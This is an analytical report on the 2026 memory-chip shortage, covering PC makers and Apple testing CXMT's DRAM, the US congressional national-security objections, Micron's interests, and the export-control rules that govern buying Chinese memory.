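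YMTC's history supports the argument. After the United States put it on the Entity List in 2022, YMTC lost its chance to supply Apple and grew instead on orders from Chinese companies that Beijing had encouraged to buy locally. HBM is now the most pressing case. US rules bar the big three from selling advanced HBM to China, while Chinese companies are making AI processors in large numbers. Huawei alone shipped 572,000 of them in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by Zhang.

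Self-sufficiency can conflict with profit. CXMT earns much more from ordinary DRAM than from HBM, so it has a financial reason to keep HBM production small. Wang and colleagues expect the government to press it to make more anyway, and they include this pressure in their forecast of 100,000 HBM wafers a month in 2028.

In ordinary years, the big three could undercut a newcomer because they have decades of experience and lower costs. During the 2026 shortage, CXMT could sell its DRAM for only 5% to 10% less than they charged and make enough to pay for new fabs. "Whoever has memory chips on hand is a winner," an executive at a company that supplies materials to Micron, CXMT and YMTC told Nikkei Asia. Yole's Huang thinks the shortage has improved Chinese makers' finances and made more buyers willing to try their chips.

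Whether the timing is right depends on how long prices stay high. At CXMT's July investor meeting, an investor asked how the company would ease worries about the memory industry's booms and busts and its heavy capital spending. Zhu pointed to the company's research and sound finances and promised to build capacity faster, according to 第一财经's *长鑫科技：将加速产能布局建设，拓展多元化产品组合* (2026). This does not explain what CXMT would do with the new plants in a slump. The executive who spoke to Nikkei Asia in February expected the boom to last at least two more years, until early 2028. Most of the Shanghai site will still be empty then, according to SemiAnalysis's estimates.

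## The device makers' case for buying Chinese memory

In the first half of 2026, several of the world's largest computer makers tested CXMT's DRAM. By August, three of them were putting small amounts of it in laptops sold outside the United States. Apple also tested it but is not known to have bought any. These companies want another supplier because the big three memory makers have too little memory left for them. However, CXMT has promised most of its output to Chinese customers, and it charges foreign buyers about as much as Samsung does.

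### From testing to small orders

In early February 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that the American computer makers HP and Dell had begun qualifying CXMT's DRAM. HP planned to watch the market until about the middle of the year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *HP, Dell, Acer and Asus Mull Using Chinese Memory Chips*. If DRAM was still scarce and prices were still rising, it would probably buy from CXMT for the first time, for products sold outside the United States. Dell was testing the chips as a precaution, and the tests did not commit it to buying any. Taiwan News reports that Dell saw CXMT as a potential "lifesaver" for the consumer electronics market.

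Acer and Asus, both Taiwanese, took a less direct route through their contract manufacturers. PC brands normally buy the processor, memory and display themselves, while contract manufacturers buy the minor parts and assemble the machine. Asus asked its Chinese contract manufacturers to find memory for some notebook projects, and Acer was willing to use Chinese chips if its manufacturers could get them. Buying this way lets a brand use the manufacturer's contacts without having to deal with CXMT itself. According to Heise's *Memory crisis*, Acer was already certifying Chinese chips. Its chairman, Jason Chen, said publicly that new Chinese capacity could ease the shortage.

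HP's condition for buying was soon met, as the contract price of the standard 8Gb DRAM chip doubled between March and September. The graphics card maker Sapphire had predicted that DRAM prices would stabilise by the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading PC manufacturers considering using Chinese memory chips, report claims*.

On 5 August Nikkei Asia reported that HP, Asus and Acer had finished qualifying CXMT's DRAM around the middle of the year and were using it in some laptops. Asia Business Daily's *Memory Chip Shortage* and Semafor's *Major PC makers turn to China’s CXMT amid memory shortage* (2026) relayed the report the same day. The quantities were small, and only a few models used the chips, none of them for the American market. Only Acer gave Nikkei Asia a statement, and Tom's Hardware's *Three major PC makers now using Chinese memory* notes that Acer did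 not deny the report. The Wall Street Journal later reported that HP and Acer were using the chips, so the claim does not depend on one newspaper's sources.

It is less clear whether Dell has bought Chinese memory. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory brands ditch Samsung and Micron for homegrown CXMT and YMTC* says that Dell, HP and the memory brand Corsair are already adopting Chinese DDR5. But Dell was not among the companies Nikkei Asia named in August, and neither Dell nor CXMT has announced a purchase. The evidence better supports the conclusion that Dell has tested the chips but may not yet have bought any.

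### What qualification involves

CXMT's DDR5 chips follow the same published standard as Samsung's, but they may still not work reliably in a particular laptop. Checking this takes months and involves signal-integrity testing, thermal work and validation of the whole platform, according to TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus*.

Signal-integrity tests check whether data arrive intact. Each data wire between the memory and the processor carries several billion bits a second, and a small error in timing or voltage can turn a one into a zero. Thermal tests check whether the memory still works when the laptop is hot. The charge in a DRAM cell leaks faster at high temperatures, so the chip has less time to renew it. Platform validation repeats the tests on complete machines, with each processor, circuit board and version of the built-in software that the manufacturer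 plans to sell.

Rare faults take the longest to find. Suppose a fault appears in one laptop in a thousand each month. If the manufacturer runs 100 laptops for a month, it has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 laptop-months of testing, such as 500 laptops running for six months. Engineers can trigger some faults sooner by running the machines hot, but they still have to be thorough, because a fault that customers discover could force the company to recall a whole model.

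A gaming PC executive told Nikkei Asia that qualification takes two quarters, which fits the time between the February and August reports. A manufacturer that waits until it runs out of memory to test a new supplier will therefore wait another six months for that supplier's chips. This is why HP and Dell began qualification before they had decided to buy.

### Apple's tests and its request to Washington

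Apple had tried to buy Chinese memory before. Its 2022 talks with YMTC ended after a backlash in Congress, according to MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Buy Memory Chips From Chinese Makers* (2026).

This time Apple went to the government early. *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report, citing six people, that by late June 2026 Apple had been lobbying the Commerce Department for more than a month. Apple was already free to buy CXMT's chips, but it wanted an assurance that the department would not put CXMT on the Entity List. Without one, Apple could spend months testing CXMT's memory and designing it into a phone, only for the department to list CXMT as it had listed YMTC.

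Bloomberg reported around the start of July that Apple was also talking to both Chinese memory makers about buying from them. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had spoken to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. Apple proposed using the Chinese chips only in devices sold in China, which would free memory from its other suppliers for devices sold in the United States. By 8 July it had started testing CXMT's DRAM for that purpose, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Apple starts testing China's CXMT memory chips* (Constantin, 2026).

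In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Apple was testing CXMT's memory in iPhones and MacBooks and that supply talks between the two companies were at an early stage. MacRumors' *Apple Testing Chinese Memory Chips in iPhones and MacBooks* (2026) reports that Apple usually has its memory configured to suit its own processors, but that US rules allow it to buy only CXMT's standard products unless it gets a licence to share technical details. Apple might therefore have to redesign parts of the devices it sells in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple tests CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks amid shortage* (2026).

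Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, made this difficulty sound smaller. At an Apple plant opening in Houston in mid-August, he declined to confirm the tests but said that Apple "has to look at all options", including more output from its existing suppliers in the United States. He added that there "isn't a lot of customization" in memory, as iClarified's *Commerce Secretary Opposes Apple's Chinese Memory Chip Plan* (2026) reports. Khan knows Apple's parts better than reporters do, but he had a reason to present standard chips as a workable choice.

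Apple does not appear to have received its assurance. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the day after the Houston opening that the administration did not favour the plan. About a week later a rumour spread that President Trump would allow the purchases, for devices sold in China, after a visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September. Micron's shares fell, although Evans (2026) warns in *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory* that the story relied heavily on a single social media post. On 8 September TechSpot's *Apple is reportedly exploring a Chinese memory supplier, and it's politically loaded* (2026) still described Apple as exploring the idea. No public approval has followed, and on 12 November the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged Lutnick to shut CXMT out of the American market, according to Reuters' *Republican senator urges ban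 on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market* (2026).

### The argument for a fourth supplier

Device makers have few alternatives to Chinese memory because the three largest memory makers serve cloud companies first. CXMT, meanwhile, is adding capacity for ordinary DRAM. In December 2025, Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, called the situation "the worst supply shortage I have ever seen", according to All About Industries' *Memory Boom in Data Centers Bottlenecks in DRAM and HBM*.

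Device makers that cannot get enough memory have made fewer devices, put less memory in each one and charged more. TechRadar reports that PC makers are saving their memory for premium models and that the research firm IDC expects the PC market to shrink by more than 11% in 2026. The Chinese phone makers Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo have each cut their shipment targets more than once. Some phones have gone back to the amount of memory their predecessors had, and Semafor reports that some PC makers are reusing outdated components in new machines.

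Customers pay much of the higher cost of memory. At contract prices, the DRAM chips for a laptop with 16 GB of DDR5 cost about $70 in October 2025 and $384 in September 2026. That increase of more than $300 is consistent with TechRadar's report that PC makers have raised prices by several hundred dollars. Dell told investors in May that it was passing higher costs on to customers while keeping tight control of its margins, according to CIO Dive. Apple raised Mac and iPad prices in June, after Cook called increases "unavoidable" in an interview relayed by Reuters' *Apple to raise prices due to memory chip shortage* (2026). Earlier that month, groups representing carmakers, retailers and electronics firms warned of dramatic price rises for American consumers.

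The buyers also argue that the market needs more competition. A PC executive quoted by Nikkei Asia put the big three's market share at more than 90%. A customer unhappy with one of them can turn only to the other two, which are also short of memory. Lenovo and Xiaomi already buy from CXMT, so an American company that refuses to do so lacks a source of memory that its Chinese competitors have.

*Should the US Buy from CXMT?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, says the main short-term benefit of permitting purchases would be bargaining power, which buyers could gain even if CXMT sold few chips abroad. The article argues that a company that has qualified CXMT's DRAM can threaten to move its orders there, and that the threat is probably credible enough to make the big three accept somewhat lower margins on ordinary DRAM. The big three have also moved from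 fixed-price agreements to deals that let them adjust the price after delivery, which leaves buyers unsure what their memory will cost. With CXMT as a possible alternative, buyers might get fixed prices back.

That last benefit, a new way to negotiate, matters mainly to PC and phone makers, which have less money to commit in advance. Many cloud companies already have price ceilings in their long-term agreements.

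### What CXMT offers foreign buyers

CXMT's prices offer little support for the consumer argument. In August, a source told Nikkei Asia, "Their DRAM is definitely no cheaper than the likes of Samsung." The Wall Street Journal reported that CXMT's prices were level with those of the big three and sometimes higher. In July, US senators used similar evidence to dispute that Apple's plan would lower prices (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

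SemiAnalysis's estimate of a 5% to 10% discount may cover all of CXMT's sales, most of which go to regular Chinese customers, while the August reports concern new customers asking for chips at short notice. Even a 10% discount would save only about $38 on the chips for a 16 GB laptop, which have risen in price by more than $300 since October 2025.

CXMT refused Apple's request for a lower price on LPDDR5X phone memory, according to a DigiTimes report cited in MacRumors' *Apple's Bid to Use Chinese Chipmaker as Leverage Backfires* (2026). According to MacRumors, CXMT cannot afford to charge less than its rivals because it has to use older lithography machines and needs about 30% more wafers to make the same amount of memory.

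That explanation does not fit CXMT's gross margin of nearly 90%. Unless LPDDR5X is far less profitable than its other products, CXMT could have afforded a discount. It did not need to offer one, because other customers would pay the full price.

The same demand limits how much foreign companies can buy. Nikkei Asia's sources said in August that these companies could not book CXMT's DRAM beyond the current quarter. A PC maker plans a laptop many months ahead and sells it for a year or more, so it cannot safely rely on a supplier that commits to only three months of deliveries. It can still use the chips to fill gaps in a few models, as HP, Asus and Acer appear to be doing.

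Zafar (2026), in *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse*, reported in June that Chinese phone makers would get priority even if Washington gave Apple an exemption. By August CXMT had reached its maximum output for the year and had little left for new international customers. DigiTimes, citing trade press, says Huawei and Xiaomi had reserved most of CXMT's output under long-term contracts at high prices. CXMT was reportedly still negotiating such contracts in November, so this account may overstate how firmly its output was committed, but new international customers still had little hope of large orders.

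Apple could benefit from buying CXMT's memory even if the purchase did not ease the overall shortage. If CXMT sold it a million chips, Apple could send a million chips from its other suppliers to the United States. But Xiaomi or another Chinese customer would then have to find a million chips elsewhere, probably from the big three. The purchase would add to total supply only if CXMT made more memory. An analyst cited in *Apple Sourcing iPhone 18 DRAM From CXMT Won’t Fix Supply Or Pricing* (Sohail, 2026) therefore thought that Apple's real aim was to reduce its risk of running short.

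Cook was cautious about the benefits. On Apple's earnings call on 30 July, he said that more DRAM suppliers would help with supply "and perhaps the pricing side", then corrected himself, saying "It's unclear on the pricing side." 9to5Mac's *Tim Cook says more memory suppliers may not necessarily mean lower product* (2026) includes both remarks. Oreskovic's *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* (2026) quotes only the first, which makes Cook sound more hopeful about prices than he was.

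More memory would also have solved only part of Apple's supply problem. Apple warned on the same call that shortages would limit iPhone and Mac sales in the following months, and Oreskovic reports that the company was having trouble getting enough advanced processors.

ChinaTalk's bargaining argument depends on the big three being afraid to lose orders, not on CXMT having low prices or many chips to spare today. During a shortage they have little reason to be afraid, because Samsung can sell other customers any chips that Apple turns down. DigiTimes reports that Apple's approach to CXMT backfired and left Samsung and SK hynix with more pricing power. That conclusion goes too far, since prices were already rising for other reasons. The report also relies partly on the South Korean trade press, which covers both companies closely. But there is no sign that the big three lowered their prices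 for Apple.

### Why buyers fear the big three

Even outside the United States, PC makers have used only small amounts of CXMT's memory. American law cannot explain their caution, since CXMT's chips are not banned in the United States, and a Taiwanese company selling a laptop in Germany has still less reason to worry about US rules. An executive at one PC company told Nikkei Asia, "We dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment."

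The executive was afraid of upsetting Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Those companies decide how much memory each customer gets, and during a shortage a customer can't make up the difference elsewhere. Suppose a PC maker needs 100 units of memory a month and the big three deliver 85. Buying five from CXMT brings it to 90, but if the big three then cut their deliveries by 6%, it loses slightly more than it gained. CXMT may also have nothing to sell it the following quarter, which would leave it with about 80 units a month.

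Reducing deliveries to a disloyal customer would cost the big three almost nothing, because other customers are waiting for the chips. They could offer that customer less at the next monthly or quarterly negotiation, without breaking a contract or announcing a penalty. The customer might never know whether it was being punished or memory had become scarcer for everyone.

No one has publicly shown that any of the three has done this or threatened to. The fear still affects orders, because a buyer cannot find out whether it is justified without taking the risk. Apple's experience with flash memory may also worry smaller companies. In late October, MacRumors relayed a Wall Street Journal report that suppliers Apple had once "bullied" were "getting their revenge" during the shortage. The suppliers may be doing little more than charging Apple the market price, but Apple's buying power lets it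 absorb that more easily than Acer can.

Orders are small partly because PC makers are afraid and partly because CXMT has few chips to spare. Politics more clearly explains their decision to keep the chips out of machines sold in the United States, since the Pentagon lists CXMT as a Chinese military company and lawmakers want tougher restrictions. Outside the United States, CXMT's limited supply makes it hard to say how many more chips the PC makers would buy if they were not afraid.

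Bargaining power could shift from the big three to their customers once memory is easier to get, which would make a threat to buy elsewhere worthwhile. TechRadar compares the PC makers' qualification work to a switch they can use when conditions change. CXMT wants to expand abroad, according to Semafor's *Chinese chip giant plays down US curbs* (2026). Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, expects Chinese memory makers to have an outsized effect in the next downturn.

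In July, Micron pressed the White House to block Apple's plan to buy Chinese memory chips, warning that it could devastate the American chip industry (Chawake, 2026, *Micron fights to kill Apple’s Chinese memory chip plan*). Apple's orders posed little threat to Micron in 2026, when Micron could sell everything it made. The greater risk to Micron is that Apple will have already qualified CXMT's chips when the shortage ends.

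## The national-security case against Chinese memory

Like Micron, Apple's critics in Congress worry about what will happen after the shortage. On 29 July 2026 seven senators, four Republicans and three Democrats, asked Tim Cook to promise that Apple would never use memory from CXMT or YMTC. They argued that buying it would affect the memory market and American security "for years after supply has returned to normal". Their strongest arguments concern low prices and dependence later in the decade. Much less evidence supports some officials' claim that the chips themselves could be used for spying.

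### What the objectors want

Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, led the group. Their letter asked Cook to answer seven questions by 21 August (Senator Chuck Schumer's office, 2026). The senators wanted Apple's promise to cover every product, including those sold only in China. They also asked what Apple had told the Chinese companies about its designs and plans, and whether it had asked American or allied memory makers for more chips.

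Apple had assured lawmakers that the chips would be used only in devices for China, according to MacRumors' *Senators Demand Apple Commit to Not Buying Chinese Memory Chips* (2026), but the senators did not expect that limit to last. They wrote that once Apple had qualified a chip, using it worldwide would be "a single procurement decision away". This is a fair point about the engineering, since testing is the slow part, but worldwide use would also require more chips than CXMT had to sell in 2026.

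Apple did not immediately comment on the letter, according to *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies* (2026), a Bloomberg report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted. The company is not known to have answered publicly since. A week before the deadline, its chief operating officer said Apple had to look at all options, which fell short of the promise the senators wanted.

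John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and George Whitesides, a Democratic representative, had already asked the government to go further. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 14 July, they asked him to speed up a review that could put CXMT on the Entity List and to tighten the restrictions on YMTC. They also wanted the government to bar American companies from putting either company's memory in AI systems, data centres, federal computers or critical infrastructure, and to agree a common approach with South Korea, Japan and the European Union. The committee's announcement, *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026), is subtitled "Hold Firm on Chinese Memory Chips Ban", although there was no general ban on buying the chips.

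Lutnick told the Wall Street Journal on 14 August that the Trump administration was "not in favor of" Apple's plan, and that the answer to the shortage was not "great American companies using Chinese memory". Asked whether he had told Apple so, he replied, "Plainly." Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* that Lutnick had no rule to enforce this opinion.

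He has not created one either. On 12 November Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Lutnick to bar CXMT from the American market and deny it American technology. Cotton wrote that CXMT "poses a growing risk to our economic prosperity and military superiority". *Trump's Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that by then the Commerce Department had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025, its longest pause in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June that the administration was holding off on listing CXMT and more than 100 other companies. President Trump was preparing to discuss export controls with Xi Jinping in September, which may have been one reason to wait.

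Cotton's request about technology would hurt CXMT more than his request for a market ban. PC makers already keep CXMT's chips out of the laptops they sell in the United States, so a ban would change little for them at first.

### Military ties

The lawmakers' evidence of military ties consists mostly of past US government decisions. The Pentagon lists CXMT and YMTC as Chinese military companies, and the Commerce Department put YMTC on the Entity List in 2022. Moolenaar and Whitesides also cite CXMT's role in military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of having civilian companies and the armed forces share technology. The senators add that state shareholders owned more than 35% of CXMT before it listed in Shanghai.

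Officials who make these designations can use unpublished intelligence, so the listings are some evidence of military ties. But neither letter names a weapon that contains CXMT's memory or a contract between CXMT and the Chinese military. State ownership is weak evidence of military work, since most of the money came from a city that wanted a chip industry. The Pentagon has also been less consistent than the letters suggest. It removed both companies from its list in February 2026 and then put them back. According to CSIS, it did not explain the removal.

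Moolenaar and Whitesides also argue that every American purchase would "directly subsidize" the Chinese military's development of memory technology. This was doubtful in 2026, because CXMT was already selling all it could make, at high prices. An order from Apple would only have replaced one from a Chinese customer and left CXMT's income about the same. An Apple order would add much more to CXMT's income in a slump, when the company might otherwise have to leave machines idle.

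A May 2025 letter published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office (2025) makes a more specific argument about high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It raises the concern that China would use AI, which depends on HBM, to modernise its armed forces. It cites estimates that CXMT was only three years behind the leaders in HBM and planned to produce HBM3 by early 2026. HBM has a clearer military use than phone memory, but Apple wants memory for phones and laptops, and CXMT's profits are large enough to develop HBM without Apple's money.

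### Dependence on a supplier Beijing could direct

The senators asked Apple whether it had studied the danger of relying on supplies that the Chinese government could restrict or cut off. Akhter, a lawyer for Microsoft's data centres writing in a personal capacity, develops this argument most fully in *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (2026). He thinks the usual debate about whether the chips are safe is too narrow, because even a safe chip can give Beijing leverage if enough companies come to need it. Apple's approval would help a state-backed company become a worldwide supplier, even if every device with its chips stayed in China.

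Akhter cites Apple's history in China as evidence. By 2015 Apple was investing $55 billion a year in its Chinese supply chain, according to Patrick McGee's book *Apple in China*, and by its own count it has trained 28 million workers there. Beijing has been able to use that dependence. In 2018 Apple moved its mainland customers' iCloud data and encryption keys to a state-owned Chinese operator. In 2022 it limited a file-sharing feature that protesters had used to get around censorship, and in 2023 Chinese government agencies restricted the use of iPhones.

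These examples show that Beijing is willing to put pressure on Apple and can do so without supplying any memory, because it controls access to Apple's factories and customers in China. Under Apple's plan, a cut-off of CXMT's chips would mainly threaten iPhone sales in China, which Beijing could already block. The plan would therefore add only a little to Beijing's power over Apple.

A Chinese cutoff would do more harm if companies came to rely more heavily on Chinese memory. If a company bought 5% of its memory from CXMT and Beijing stopped the deliveries, it would make slightly fewer devices or pay more for replacements. If it bought 50%, it would have to stop half its production, and the remaining suppliers would need years to build enough new fabs. Having already qualified Samsung's chips would not help if Samsung had none left. Dependence anywhere near that level is not possible soon,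 because CXMT is expected to supply only about 12% of the world's DRAM by volume in 2027, most of it to Chinese customers.

Refusing Chinese memory would still leave American buyers dependent on three companies. CSIS counts heavy reliance on the two South Korean ones as a weakness in itself, because their most important plants are across the Pacific. The objectors reasonably reply that South Korea is an American ally and is much less likely than China to cut off supplies in a dispute with Washington. But Chinese suppliers would gain the power Akhter fears only if some of the big three shrank or left the market, so the risk depends heavily on prices.

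### Low prices after the shortage

The senators say Beijing has followed a "playbook" in steel, batteries and shipbuilding. The state pays for more factories than the market needs, prices fall too low for unsubsidised producers to survive, and buyers become dependent on China. On this view, CXMT's early losses, which Hefei's investment companies covered for years, were the first stage.

CXMT is not selling cheaply now, and the senators noted that it had recently raised prices for existing customers. Their warning about low prices is therefore a forecast about the next slump, and CXMT's behaviour in this market does not yet support it.

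CXMT's higher production costs would make a price war expensive for it. If a chip costs a rival $1.00 to make and costs CXMT $1.30, then at a price of $1.10 the rival earns ten cents while CXMT loses twenty. To make the rival lose money, CXMT would have to sell below $1.00 and lose more than thirty cents per chip. A company with ordinary shareholders would soon stop, but CXMT's shareholders waited almost a decade for a profit, and the company now has a large amount of cash.

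The big three have even more cash, and it is hard to imagine Samsung leaving the memory business because of CXMT. CXMT's expansion would more likely do damage by discouraging competitors from building new factories. A company planning a fab has to estimate prices many years ahead. If it expects CXMT to keep expanding through a slump, it may cancel the fab long before any memory maker goes bankrupt, and the most expensive sites would probably be cancelled first. Micron plans to spend $250 billion on projects in New York, Idaho and Virginia, and Bloomberg reported that American memory plants already needed government incentives to be viable.

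This is the best part of the objectors' case. It does not require hostile intent from CXMT, since a company that refuses to cut production when prices fall would have much the same effect. CXMT's chairman gave investors no sign in July that the company would slow down in a slump.

Keeping Apple away from CXMT would only partly protect those factories. CXMT could still undercut its rivals in China, and the chips that Samsung and Micron could no longer sell there would push down prices elsewhere. Objectors reply that Apple's approval matters more than its orders, because other companies copy the industry's most demanding buyer. This is plausible, although HP, Asus and Acer finished qualifying CXMT's memory without waiting for Apple.

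The United States also subsidises its memory makers. The Commerce Department has awarded Micron more than $6 billion, according to CSIS. The objectors can fairly reply that this sum is a small share of Micron's planned spending, whereas the city of Hefei funded most of CXMT's first phase.

### Technology from South Korea

South Korean prosecutors have accused several former Samsung employees of leaking the company's confidential information to CXMT, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Memory-Chip Challenger Faces A Test Of How Far US Curbs Can Reach* (2026). A conviction would establish that an employee took the information, but would not by itself show that CXMT asked for it or that the chips it sells today depend on it.

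The senators asked Apple whether the Chinese companies' memory relied on American or allied intellectual property, whether those companies had licences for the relevant patents, and what legal trouble Apple might face if they did not. The senators did not accuse CXMT of theft. A patent holder can sue any company that sells a finished phone containing the chip, as well as the chipmaker, and can ask the American authorities to block imports. Selling the phones only in China would reduce that risk but not remove it, because the big three can hold Chinese patents too.

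The allegations matter to the wider argument because they affect how people explain CXMT's progress. If CXMT caught up partly by using Samsung's research, Samsung paid for a competitor's development, and buying from CXMT encourages more of the same. If it caught up mainly through its own engineering and long-term investment, the complaint is only that it is a strong competitor. The prosecutors' accusations alone are not enough to show how much each contributed.

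### Tampering

Some American officials fear that Chinese memory in phones, PCs and household electronics could end up in military equipment, and that China could then use it for spying or cyberattacks in a crisis. 황 (2026), in *美의회, CXMT 국가안보 조사 추진⋯"국가안보 시한폭탄"*, relays these fears from the New York Post, which quoted unnamed sources. One source called CXMT's growth a time bomb for national security, but none described a chip found to be compromised. At least six members of Congress planned to ask the administration for a formal investigation of CXMT, and Congress was considering requiring one in the annual defence bill. In late July, it was still undecided whether an investigation would happen or what it would cover.

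Spying with a DRAM chip would be difficult. The chip stores and returns data on the processor's command and has no internet connection of its own. A maker could in principle hide a circuit that changed certain data when a particular pattern appeared, but the circuit would still need other parts or malicious software to send information out of the device. A solid-state drive is a more plausible target, because it keeps data after the power goes off and contains a small processor that runs its own software. Tampering is therefore a more serious question for YMTC's drives than for the DRAM that Apple has been testing.

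Hidden circuits are hard to find, so the lack of a known case does not prove that the chips are safe. That is a good reason to keep them out of weapons and sensitive government computers, but not out of phones sold in Shanghai. Congress has already barred federal agencies from buying products that use the chips, starting in December 2027.

American lawmakers demanded better evidence when China made the same kind of claim. In May 2023 Beijing banned operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips, saying the company had failed a cybersecurity review. Two House committees wrote to Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, that there was "no evidence of any such security risks" and that Beijing had not described any. Their letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), called the ban economic coercion. Anyone who accepts that standard should apply it to CXMT's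 chips too.

As part of their question about data, the senators asked what access CXMT's and YMTC's staff would have to Apple's design and production facilities, and what they could learn there. This risk is more plausible than a hidden circuit, because suppliers' engineers often work closely with a customer's. Apple could reduce the risk by buying standard chips, which need less cooperation.

### Apple and YMTC in 2022

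Congress has stopped Apple from buying Chinese memory before. In 2022, Apple evaluated YMTC's NAND flash for the iPhone. That August, Schumer and six other senators asked the Commerce Department to blacklist YMTC, as Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. senators Schumer, Warner join calls to blacklist Chinese chipmaker YMTC* reports. Schumer, Marco Rubio, Mark Warner and John Cornyn then wrote to Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, to ask for a public review of the risks YMTC posed. ITPro's *US lawmakers warn Apple against using Chinese chips in next iPhone* describes that letter as a challenge to Apple's plans for its next phone.

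Apple gave up the idea, and the Commerce Department put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022. The senators who wrote to Cook in 2026 reminded him that Apple had "thought better of it" after Congress took an interest. Two of them, Mike Crapo and James Risch of Idaho, had also signed the August 2022 letter with Schumer.

The episode shows that political pressure can stop a purchase that no law prohibits. But the pressure may not have achieved what the objectors wanted. YMTC might have grown even faster by selling to Apple, but it still grew on Chinese orders after losing Apple's business.

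Apple also had less to lose in 2022 because memory prices were falling in the second half of that year, so the company could return to its usual suppliers without paying much more or making fewer phones. Giving up a possible supplier was harder during the 2026 shortage, and Apple was still testing CXMT's chips two weeks after the senators wrote.

### Where Micron's interest fits

Micron has been among the strongest opponents of Apple's plan. It argues that Chinese companies can expand on terms no private company can match, and that cheap chips now would reduce investment and increase dependence later. Apple has replied by pointing to memory makers' high profit margins and Micron's preference for AI customers, according to *Chinese Memory Chips Put Apple Under Senate Pressure* (2026), an article that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted. Both companies describe the market accurately, and both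 would profit if the government agreed with them.

Some of the senators also have local interests. They wrote that Apple's decision would come just as workers in Indiana, Idaho, New York and Virginia were expanding American memory production, and four of the seven represent one of those states. Micron has its headquarters in Idaho and is building there and in New York, and SK hynix is building a packaging plant in Indiana. The other three senators represent New Hampshire, New Jersey and Nebraska, which are not among the states listed, so local jobs cannot fully explain the letter.

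Security and trade concerns were already mixed in 2023. While Beijing was still investigating Micron, Schumer (2023) asked the intelligence agencies to assess CXMT urgently and called for adding it to the Entity List. In the same letter, he discussed who might replace Micron's lost production in China. After the ban, the Republican committee chairmen Michael McCaul and Mike Gallagher also asked Raimondo to list CXMT, which Fortune (2023) describes as a Micron competitor. They wanted to punish Beijing for what it had done to Micron, and CXMT was a convenient target.

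An argument that serves Micron's interests can still be right, but the arguments that help it most deserve closer scrutiny, especially the one about low prices. Micron would benefit from keeping CXMT out whether CXMT planned a price war or was simply a competent competitor. Akhter's position is harder to explain by self-interest. He acknowledges that Microsoft gains from cheaper and more plentiful memory and that his proposal would keep a supplier out of the Western market in the near term.

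### The objectors' alternatives

A ban on buying from CXMT would not produce more memory. Most of the objectors accept this and want the United States and its allies to make more. In a press release about the letter to Apple, Senator Chuck Schumer said the company should be buying chips "stamped 'Made in America'", but very few are available. CSIS reports that Micron, the only American memory maker, produces less than 2% of its memory in the United States.

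Estimates of how far that will rise differ widely. CSIS gives a goal of 10% within a decade, while Bloomberg reports that Micron eventually wants to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States. The CSIS figure may be a goal for the American share of world production, which would explain the gap. Neither would help laptop buyers in 2026 or 2027.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, blames the Trump administration for the lack of new plants. In a letter to Lutnick of 22 July (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026), he praises the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. He cites reports that the Commerce Department has delayed or reconsidered money promised to Samsung and SK hynix. He warns that device makers will turn to CXMT if American and Korean companies cannot meet demand.

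However, Khanna's two main examples are subsidies that would do little for PC buyers, because neither would have added any ordinary DRAM even if paid on time. SK hynix was to receive $458 million towards a $3.87 billion HBM plant in Indiana. Samsung was to receive $4.74 billion towards a $37 billion investment in Texas to make logic chips, which do calculations instead of storing data.

Khanna is more persuasive about the consequences of doing nothing. He cites price increases of 15% to 25% on some electronics and a forecast of 22% fewer phones under $400 through 2027. Nine trade associations similarly warned Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about harm to manufacturers, consumers and critical infrastructure, according to TIA's *Industry Coalition Letter on Memory Shortage*. They too asked for more American and allied capacity. CSIS mentions that memory makers could partner with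 other chipmakers and convert those companies' existing plants.

The associations also asked the government to ensure that companies serving consumers get a share of the memory already available. This could help much sooner than a new fab, but it would take chips away from data centres. All three big memory makers oppose it, arguing that government intervention would distort the market. Moolenaar and Whitesides, who want to protect America's lead in AI, did not recommend it.

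## What US law forbids and what it leaves open

American companies may legally buy standard memory chips from both CXMT and YMTC, which is why the senators had to ask Apple for a promise. US export controls restrict what companies send to the two Chinese firms, including technical information, but mostly don't restrict purchases from them. Other laws limit what the federal government may buy, and the strictest of these takes effect only in December 2027.

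### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's export rules cover goods, software and technical information. They apply to anything in the United States, to American products abroad, and to some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. An engineer who emails an unpublished circuit drawing from California to Hefei has exported it.

The Entity List supplements these rules. Section 744.11 requires a licence for exports to listed organisations, to the extent each entry specifies, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. YMTC's entry, dating from December 2022, covers everything subject to the export rules, so an American supplier needs a licence to send YMTC even a replacement pump or a software update.

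An American company does not need a licence to buy from YMTC. Stanciuc points out that Apple could order off-the-shelf memory from either Chinese company and negotiate the price. Being YMTC's customer would still be awkward, because returning a faulty chip from the United States, for example, would be an export and require a licence.

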